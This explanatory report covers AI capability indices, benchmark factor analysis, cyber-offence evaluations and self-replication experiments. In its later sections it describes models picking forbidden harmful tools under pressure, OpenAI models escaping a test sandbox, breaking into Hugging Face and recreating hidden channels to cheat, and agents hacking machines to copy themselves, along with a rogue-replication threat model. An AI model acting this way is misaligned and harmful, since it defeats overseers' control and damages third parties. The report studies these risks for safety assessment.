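An error of 3.5 months is small when estimating roughly when AI systems in general will acquire an ability, but large for a developer who has to decide about one model. Two models could both score 155 on the index, with one 4.4 points better at the steps of the invented attack than expected from its score and the other 4.4 points worse. The better one would complete all 32 steps 52% of the time, and the worse one 3%. Gaps that big would be common, since about one model in three is further from its predicted value than the typical error. About one in 20 would be off by more than 8.5 points, or seven months.

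### Abilities that rise together over time

Two unrelated abilities can be strongly correlated if both improve from year to year. In this invented example, 12 models take a test of Spanish grammar and a test of finding software flaws. The first number in each pair is the grammar score.

| Release year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10, 10 | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 20 |
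| 2025 | 30, 30 | 30, 40 | 40, 30 | 40, 40 |
| 2026 | 50, 50 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 | 60, 60 |

Within any one year, the correlation between skill at grammar and skill at finding flaws is exactly zero. For example, of the two 2026 models that are best at grammar, one is good at finding flaws and the other isn't. But across all 12 models the correlation is 0.91, because the later models are better at everything. If you remove models A and D from each year, the remaining model that is better at grammar is always the worse one at finding flaws that year, but the correlation across the years is still 0.83.

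Epoch AI warns that its own figures have this problem. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that current models differ on time horizons and on FrontierMath, although both measures correlate highly with other tests over the years.

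Comparing only models released within a few months of each other removes most of the trend, but it also narrows the range of index scores, which lowers the correlation even when the connection is real. Suppose again that the correlation is 0.9 across models whose index scores have a spread of 10 points. Among models from one season, the spread might be only 3 points, and the same relationship would then give a correlation of 0.53. The leftover error is 4.4 points in both cases. A low correlation among models released around the same time is therefore weak evidence that two abilities are unrelated, and it is better to compare the errors in points.

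Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to separate the time trend from the rest of the variation in real benchmark scores. The scores came from the firm Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations (some were the same model at different effort settings) on 12 benchmarks. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden abilities that would explain why test scores move together. When Zhu fitted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the tests shared, and release date alone predicted about half of the variation in that factor.

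Zhu then subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The largest factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an earlier analysis that Zhu used as a template, adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So a common factor survives these adjustments, but it is weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

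Zhu's other test is closer to how a safety team would use an index. Zhu hid one of four benchmarks at a time and predicted the scores on it from other information. The four benchmarks test professional work and multi-step tool use, and include Terminal-Bench, in which a model operates a computer through its command line.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale of the model | 46% |
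| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

The general average predicted scores much better than the date did, so the agreement between benchmarks isn't only an effect of time. Its typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, or 4.7 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, which is close to the 4.4 in the earlier calculation. Using three factors improved the predictions slightly, but the gain disappeared when Zhu switched to decision-tree methods, which fitted the data less well. The 11 remaining benchmarks always included the other three tests of professional work, which made the task easier than predicting an ability that has no similar test.

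As long as developers keep improving both abilities, the shared trend can help an official estimate roughly when the best models will be able to do something, but it does not help someone decide which of three models released this spring needs stricter safeguards. Zhu therefore advises people choosing between models to compare those released in the same period.

### One general ability or several

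A single index would be enough if all abilities moved together, but researchers disagree about how closely they do. Kearns describes an early study of 29 language models that found three separate abilities, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and a later study in which a single factor accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight factors from 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

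Part of the disagreement comes from how factors are counted. Under a strict rule called parallel analysis, a factor counts only if it is larger than nearly all the factors that appear by chance in random data of the same size. Maimon and colleagues used rules that keep smaller factors. A factor of size 1 explains as much variance as one average test. In Zhu's data, the second factor had a size of 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to count under parallel analysis. With just 96 configurations, a real but modest second ability could easily fall below that threshold.

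The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to sets of benchmarks that don't cover all the relevant abilities. Factor analysis finds what several tests have in common, so a set with only one hacking test can't reveal a separate hacking factor, however distinct that ability is. Dangerous abilities may therefore have a factor of their own even when a study of general benchmarks finds only one factor.

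In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component, general capability, captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it did well at long office and computer-use tasks but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all OpenAI's.

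This small dimension may matter more for judging danger than its size suggests, because working through long tasks on a computer is much closer to running a cyberattack, or to operating without people, than answering questions about pictures is. GPT-5 was at the top of the general index when it came out but near the bottom on this dimension. The result is fragile, because the models had not taken all the tests, so the analyst filled the gaps with estimates from models with similar scores, and the component was only borderline significant.

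Epoch AI offers two explanations for the agreement between benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Dangerous abilities that nobody sets out to improve would rise with the index in the deep world, but in the contingent world they would lag unless they were close to something customers pay for, as finding software flaws is close to programming. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, because the company's work on coding did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

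The general dimension may also explain less of the variance in scores than it used to. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed scores on four older benchmarks separately for successive periods. One component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The drop would fit the arrival of reasoning models, which improved most at mathematics. But four models is a very small sample, and with so few, the leading component always accounts for at least a third of the variance, whatever the scores are. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by then, so small chance differences could change their ranking. Krakauer calls the conclusions provisional for lack of data.

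### Uneven profiles

An average score can hide a lot about models released at about the same time. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes general test results for 18 models, some of them with reasoning mode both on and off. The tests include AIME 2024, a mathematics competition; LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; and GAIA, a set of questions that a model can answer only by using tools, such as web search, over several steps.

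| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 70% | 90% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 87% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning mode | 30% | 63% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 51% | 35% |

QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out within weeks of each other in early 2025. Judged by mathematics and programming scores, QwQ-32B was the more capable model, but Claude answered more than six times as many GAIA questions. Across the 21 sets of scores in Shanghai AI Lab's table, the correlation between AIME 2024 and GAIA is 0.55, compared with 0.76 between AIME 2024 and another mathematics test. Some of the gap between the two models' GAIA scores may come from the software through which they used their tools, which can suit one model better than another. An attacker using one of these models would face the same problem but could spend time fixing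 it.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar unevenness in time horizons across several fields, mostly using other people's benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were dozens of times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were growing at a similar pace. A 32-fold gap, for example, would be five doublings. At five index points per doubling, the weaker ability would be 25 points behind, or 20 months at 15 points a year. This is much larger than the typical errors calculated from correlations, but the results don't conflict, because a correlation measures only whether the same models do well on both tests. It can be high even when every model is far better at one kind of task than at the other.

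A constant gap does little harm to forecasts, because anyone who knows its size can allow for it, but a gap that closes suddenly is a problem. A project that needs several abilities can't succeed until all of them are available, so a developer could learn more from the lowest of their scores than from the average.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's general capability correlates much more strongly with its abilities than with its tendencies, such as whether it refuses a criminal's request or breaks a rule to finish its work.

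*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's tendency to choose harmful actions, in a test where skill is nearly irrelevant. Each scenario gives the model a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The model is told what damage the harmful tool would do and is forbidden to use it. The safe tool always returns an error. Up to 12 messages then put increasing pressure on the model, for example by announcing a nearer deadline or a larger financial loss. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a system copying itself or gathering resources for itself).

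Across 12 models, the average rate of forbidden choices was 19% without pressure and 47% with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%, though each was among its company's most capable models at the time. Newer or larger models were not consistently better or worse. Without pressure, the rate rose from 4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 16% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 2% for o3.

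Sehwag and colleagues compared these rates with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. Even the direction of the relationship is unclear. They write in the text that more capable models were slightly safer, but in the caption to their graph they give the same 0.10 as a correlation with the rate of forbidden choices, which would make more capable models slightly less safe. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. LMArena ratings also depend on what people like to read, and a comparison with the ECI might give a different result.

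How often models chose the forbidden tool also depended on details that would not matter to a careful person. When the harmful tools were given harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's rate of choosing them rose from 16% to 59%, although the warnings stayed the same. With the original names, its rate was 4% in the biology scenarios and 31% in the cybersecurity scenarios. A single score for a model's tendency to break such rules may therefore be as incomplete as a single score for its ability. The test also forces the model to either break the rule or leave the task unfinished, while real work usually offers other options, such as asking for help.

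Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found a similar separation within one dangerous field. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and measured how much hazardous knowledge each had, how well it resisted persistent attempts to extract help, and how useful its answers would be to a criminal when it complied. Correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every company's family of models, as expected if it tracks general capability. Changes in resistance varied by family, and the usefulness of harmful answers did not fall.

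An AI model graded the answers in this study, and its marks were about 18 to 24 points higher than those of three human experts on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the marks to rank models, not to estimate how dangerous they are. They also found that some refusals came from the company's filters around the model. On one service, such filters silently blocked up to 79% of requests, so the same model could behave quite differently in another company's product.

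In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar measured abilities, but that GPT-5.2 behaved dangerously less often in simulations.

These differences can make a model with a lower index score more dangerous than one with a higher score. In the earlier example of 200 criminal groups, a model that refused to help nine groups in ten and raised the success rate of the rest by three percentage points added 6 million dollars of expected harm a year. A weaker model that refuses only half the groups and raises the success rate of the rest by two points would add 20 million. The stronger model is less dangerous only while its refusals hold. If its developer publishes the weights, other people can train the refusals away, making it the more dangerous of the two.

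## Did the general index foresee the jump in offensive cyber ability?

Cyber offence is the best-documented case of a dangerous ability that seemed to grow faster than the general trend. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because of its skill at attacking software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected firms and open-source projects access so that they could secure their own code first. In the system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called the model a "step-change" in both finding and exploiting software flaws.

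An intruder needs to be able to find a flaw in a program, such as a line of code that could corrupt the computer's memory, and then exploit it to make the program do what the intruder wants. The evidence for a jump is much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

### A capability index for hacking

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score per model, the Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI. The score mostly measures how well a model builds exploits, and only one of the benchmarks is specifically about defence.

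The best scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from new, hard tests of exploitation. Older tests could no longer separate the best models. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems Anthropic gave it in each of ten attempts. The limits of these older tests partly explain why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Others had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic's partners received in April was stronger.

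The wide interval is appropriate because the scores come from many sources and don't all mean the same thing. Most benchmarks count only a model's first attempt, but some count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts works. Epoch AI also had to guess the highest possible score on some tests. For ExploitGym, it assumed only 65% of the flaws could be exploited in the required way, though it found any figure from 50% up gave similar results.

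### The same model on a general index

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model released soon after Mythos Preview, the company fitted a straight line to the scores of eight earlier Claude models that had each set a new company record. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress, and Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above.

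Extending both trend lines in early 2026 would therefore have predicted Mythos Preview's general ability about five months too late and its cyber ability about seven months too late. The two-month difference is too small to mean much. Anthropic gives Opus 4.7's score a 95% interval from 2.8 points below the estimate to 3.9 points above it. If Mythos Preview's score is equally uncertain, the model was between about three and nine months ahead of the general trend, almost entirely inside the range for its lead over the cyber trend. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Anthropic had few tests hard enough to measure the model well.

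The general index's trend over time did not show that a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would arrive in April. But once Anthropic had measured the model's general ability, most of its cyber gain was roughly what one would expect from that score.

This conclusion depends on comparing two imperfect lines. Epoch AI's line covers models from several companies, while Anthropic's covers only its own. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview's lead look larger or smaller. If Anthropic's internal tests include many hacking tasks, that would partly explain why the two leads agree.

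Epoch AI's public index shows little sign of a jump. It rose 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which shares a system card with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on exploit tests. But Fable 5 came out in June, and two months of growth at the usual rate could have erased any lead over the trend that existed in April.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size, since Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the earlier trend line. If he is right, the lead was a one-off gain and the underlying trend had not changed.

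### How a small general gain became a large gain in exploits

Anthropic's later tests of Claude Opus 4.8 allow a closer comparison, because the company gave three of its models the same cyber tests with their safeguards switched off. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description. ExploitBench awards up to 16 marks for stages of an exploit. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser, without some of its usual protections, and tries to turn one into a working exploit. The general scores come from a reduced set of 11 evaluations.

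| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73% | 79% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, marks out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 35% | 69% | 87% |
| Firefox, full working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the general index rose 2.8 points, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. The success rate on CyberGym rose four percentage points, while the rate of full Firefox exploits rose 62.

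The S-curve behind the index can produce a jump like this even when exploitation still tracks general ability. A curve drawn through the full-exploit results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 has a very steep slope, about 1.5 per index point, and predicts an 86% success rate for a model at 158.3. Mythos Preview achieved 71%, so its jump was slightly smaller than the curve implies.

The prediction is fragile. If the true gap between the two Opus models were 2.4 points instead of 1.4, the same calculation would give 52%, and the estimated gap could easily be off by one point. Anthropic also says it experimented with ways to limit Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, which could make the curve look steeper than it is. Nobody could have made this forecast before April, because Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview. The calculation shows only that a jump of this size is compatible with a steady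 link between general ability and exploitation.

Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successful runs in the 250-trial Firefox test used the same two flaws. The curve may have been so steep because a model that learned to exploit those two could succeed in most of the trials at once. The headline percentage exaggerated how suddenly the ability improved, but the ability did improve. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

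### Simulated attacks on a company

Real intrusions involve many more steps than a single exploit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. An early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

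Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed a full takeover, though Opus 4.6 was already getting through half the steps. With Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by six, a moderate gain, but full takeovers began to happen occasionally, as one might expect when an attack requires completing every step in a long chain.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. These samples are so small that two equally good models with nine successes in 20 attempts between them would show a split as uneven as six and three more than a third of the time. AISI nevertheless draws the sensible practical lesson that a company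 can noticeably improve a model's dangerous abilities without announcing a new model.

AISI also tracks time horizons on shorter cyber tasks, and its estimates of their growth have changed quickly:

| Date of estimate | Time for the cyber horizon to double |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Faster than both earlier trends, but no new figure |

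The first two rows differ partly because they cover different periods. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave eight months as an upper bound and illustrated it with progress since early 2023, while the later estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

The February figure is close to the general pace. AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Epoch AI estimated that each doubling corresponds to five index points. At that rate, the cyber horizon was growing by about 13 points a year and the software horizon by about 14, which is also the ECI's recent pace. Cyber ability and general ability were therefore rising at similar rates until early 2026.

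AISI cannot tell whether the two newest models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The longest task in its test takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process per task. The test can therefore show that the model was ahead of the trend, but it cannot measure how far ahead.

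According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), AISI believes that offensive cyber abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. That fits the similar doubling times. It also suggests that a developer who wants a good programming assistant may unintentionally build one that is also good at hacking, and would have to work to prevent it.

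The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### The flood of newly disclosed flaws

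The most striking real-world evidence concerns finding security flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in a public catalogue. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

Spending rose at the same time. Project Glasswing offered its partners up to 100 million dollars in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. May's figure was about 3.6 times the baseline. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending on the search, a 3.6-fold increase in spending would explain the whole rise without any improvement in the models. If the easiest flaws are found first and the number found rises only with the square root of spending, spending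 would have to rise 13-fold. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to decide between these explanations.

Reports from companies with access were favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. These companies chose to take part in the programme and did not run controlled comparisons with older models on the same budget.

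Sceptics of the jump have a good case. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. When Mythos Preview searched it, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's ability.

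Neither result is conclusive. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs, so it may have had few flaws left to find, and recognising a flaw that someone else has discovered is easier than searching a large body of code for it. But both suggest that older models were already good at finding flaws and that people had not used them at this scale. Epoch AI reaches much the same view and thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms. The model's skill at exploitation helps with this, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

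The sceptics' evidence casts little doubt on the exploitation results. A model that finds few new flaws in curl could still be much better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws in other programs, including flaws that the owners know about but haven't repaired yet.

### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies two capability thresholds to the same kind of evidence. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only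 a general goal.

OpenAI first applied the High level on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, because it had not established that the model met the definition. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and on 1 September it announced its finding that the model was at that level.

The two declarations came about seven months apart, and the general index rose roughly eight points in that time. These figures are a poor estimate of the distance between the two levels, because a precautionary declaration may come before the ability does. If GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High, a later model must have been the first to reach it, and the real interval was shorter.

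The definitions also refer to well-defended targets, which AISI's simulated networks did not include. A high score on those networks therefore can't show that a model meets either definition, so a company has to rely partly on judgement and on tests it doesn't publish in full.

### From ability to harm

GPT-5.5 had matched the early version of Mythos Preview on several tests, yet Epoch AI notes that its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is weak evidence of safety, though some people took comfort from it. Even if a model raised the chance of a catastrophe to 20% a year, the first two months after its release would pass without one 96% of the time.

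Safeguards also reduce what most users can do with a model. With its safeguards on, Opus 4.8's success rate on CyberGym fell from 79% to 1%, and Anthropic reports that it failed every trial of the Firefox test. These results describe ordinary use rather than determined attempts to bypass the safeguards, but they show why a model's measured ability can be a poor guide to the harm it causes.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises OpenAI's preliminary account of a serious incident in July. During an internal test of cyber ability, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

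The incident partly answers the objection that AI systems had succeeded only in simulations, because Hugging Face's network was in daily use at a real company. It does not show how a model would fare against a bank or a power grid. Besides ability, the harm required that the models be inclined to break the rules of the test and that the barriers around them fail.

There had also been a warning some weeks earlier, when, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training used shared infrastructure to cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel. The company's own records revealed this tendency, which no general or cyber capability score would have shown.

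CSIS describes the danger from AI in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes possible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything that helps the actor reach it, such as money, skill and access. AI adds rungs to the ladder. A criminal group with expert hackers may need only one more rung, while a beginner needs many, so the same model can get the group through the gate and leave the beginner far below it. In the July incident, the models climbed most of the ladder themselves, starting from an environment their developer had given them.

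Defenders can use the same abilities. After the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Developers have also begun adding stronger protections to their mainstream models. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, was the first Opus model to launch with cyber safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1.

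## What would it take for an AI system to keep itself running and spread?

As long as an AI system runs only on computers that its developer controls, the developer can stop it by switching them off. A system that could obtain other computers, and replace them as people shut them down, would no longer depend on a human operator. METR calls this rogue replication. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treats rogue replication and automating AI research as the two abilities that would make an AI takeover much more plausible. If AI systems have neither ability, METR considers the risk of takeover low, though it allows that one could happen in other ways, such as through sabotage by AI agents that a company relies on.

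### When a population of copies grows

To survive without human help, a system would have to acquire machines and also keep them while people tried to take them back. Suppose that each week it gains a share g of the number of machines it already has and loses a share r. Then

machines next week = machines this week × (1 + g − r).

The population grows if g is larger than r and shrinks if g is smaller. These two invented cases both start with 1,000 machines:

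| Gained per week | Lost per week | After 10 weeks | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 817 | 350 | 122 |
| 10% | 8% | 1,219 | 2,800 | 7,842 |

The system acquires machines at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how fast people remove them. At a gain of 10% a week, each machine brings in another every ten weeks on average. If people remove 12% a week, a machine lasts about eight weeks, too short a time to replace itself. If they remove 8%, it lasts twelve and a half. The average number of machines each one brings in before it is removed is the multiplication factor k, a term also used for chain reactions. It is 0.83 in the shrinking population and 1.25 in the growing one.

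A capability index gives some information about g but almost none about r, which depends on how quickly owners notice an intruder and how well they work together to remove it. A single patch to widely used software could raise r within days, and a new flaw could lower it just as quickly, so the population can start or stop growing without any change in the index.

A system below the threshold can still do damage. The shrinking population in the table would do 50,000 machine-weeks of work before it died out, which is nearly a thousand years of work for one machine. A population above the threshold can also die out by chance. With a gain of 10% and a loss of 8%, this happens 80% of the time if the system starts on one machine, but only 11% of the time if it starts on ten. Early removal is therefore much more effective than the same effort later.

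### Separate skills and the whole job

AISI's RepliBench uses simplified tasks to test some of the skills needed for self-replication. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new computers and keeping access to them. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

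A model's average success rate across stages is a poor guide to how often it would complete all of them, because the chances of success at independent stages multiply. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages completes all four 13% of the time, while one with success rates of 95%, 95%, 40% and 10% has the same average but completes all four less than 4% of the time. AISI's results look more like the uneven case, because the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

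Later experiments tested the whole sequence. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes work by Palisade Research, a security research group, in which an agent had to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. If the general index rose by 15 points over the same period, steady progress on it was enough to make a rare result common, and a logistic curve through the two results has a slope of about 0.28 per point. This is slightly steeper than the 0.2 in the earlier invented examples and far shallower than the 1.5 for full Firefox exploits.

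Palisade made the task easier by using target computers with weak defences and telling the agents which ones to attack. Models such as Claude and GPT can't reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, an open model. The experiment therefore shows that these models can copy a model, but not that they could get their own weights out of a company.

Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In it, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. If the simulation left out removals, defenders could stop such growth only by shutting down each machine within about 76 minutes on average. Palisade calls the result an upper limit. Real agents would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors, and most hardened defences would stop them at once.

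Computing power is central to the dispute over whether a rogue system could spread. Sceptics argue that capable models are too large to move easily and would struggle to find enough powerful processors. In experiments published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic tested whether small models could avoid this problem by spreading across cheap, internet-connected household devices, which are often poorly secured. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) could complete individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed the sequence, but only in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security measures.

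Palisade did get Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, to copy itself from one country to the next. Each successful move took about 50 minutes. The two results are compatible because Palisade supplied suitable target machines. Together they suggest that a small model's success depends heavily on which machines it can reach.

Anthropic forecasts that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Being able to replicate doesn't mean that copies would spread faster than people removed them. Anthropic expects such systems to replicate slowly, and dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

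Outside experts disagreed about how much the experiments mean. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried that a program that could improvise its way into unfamiliar devices would be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Ji's position fits the evidence best, because the tests measured whether models could make copies under favourable conditions, not how long the copies would survive people's attempts to remove them.

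If small models are most likely to spread, the record score on a capability index is the wrong number to watch. The record-setting models need powerful machines, and their developers guard the weights. A small open model can gain the missing skills months later without setting any record. Using outside data, AISI put the general gap between open and closed models in 2025 at four to eight months, or five to ten index points if the index rises 15 points a year.

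### Time horizon as a stand-in for autonomy

Because direct tests of replication are scarce and artificial, METR has also relied on the time horizon. It measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It used the past growth in the horizons of OpenAI's models to project a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. METR judged that level too low for rogue replication, because a system that police and fraud investigators were trying to find would have to reliably carry out much more complex operations.

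METR uses the time horizon as a rule-out test. A low score shows that a model lacks the ability, but a high score shows little. METR also includes a margin for the difference between tests and real work. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

The margin soon narrowed. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That is above METR's worst case for April, although the projection covered only OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks. The interval extends well past 20 hours, the level METR had judged too low, so nobody could confidently place the model below that level on this measure alone, but that doesn't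 mean the model could run itself.

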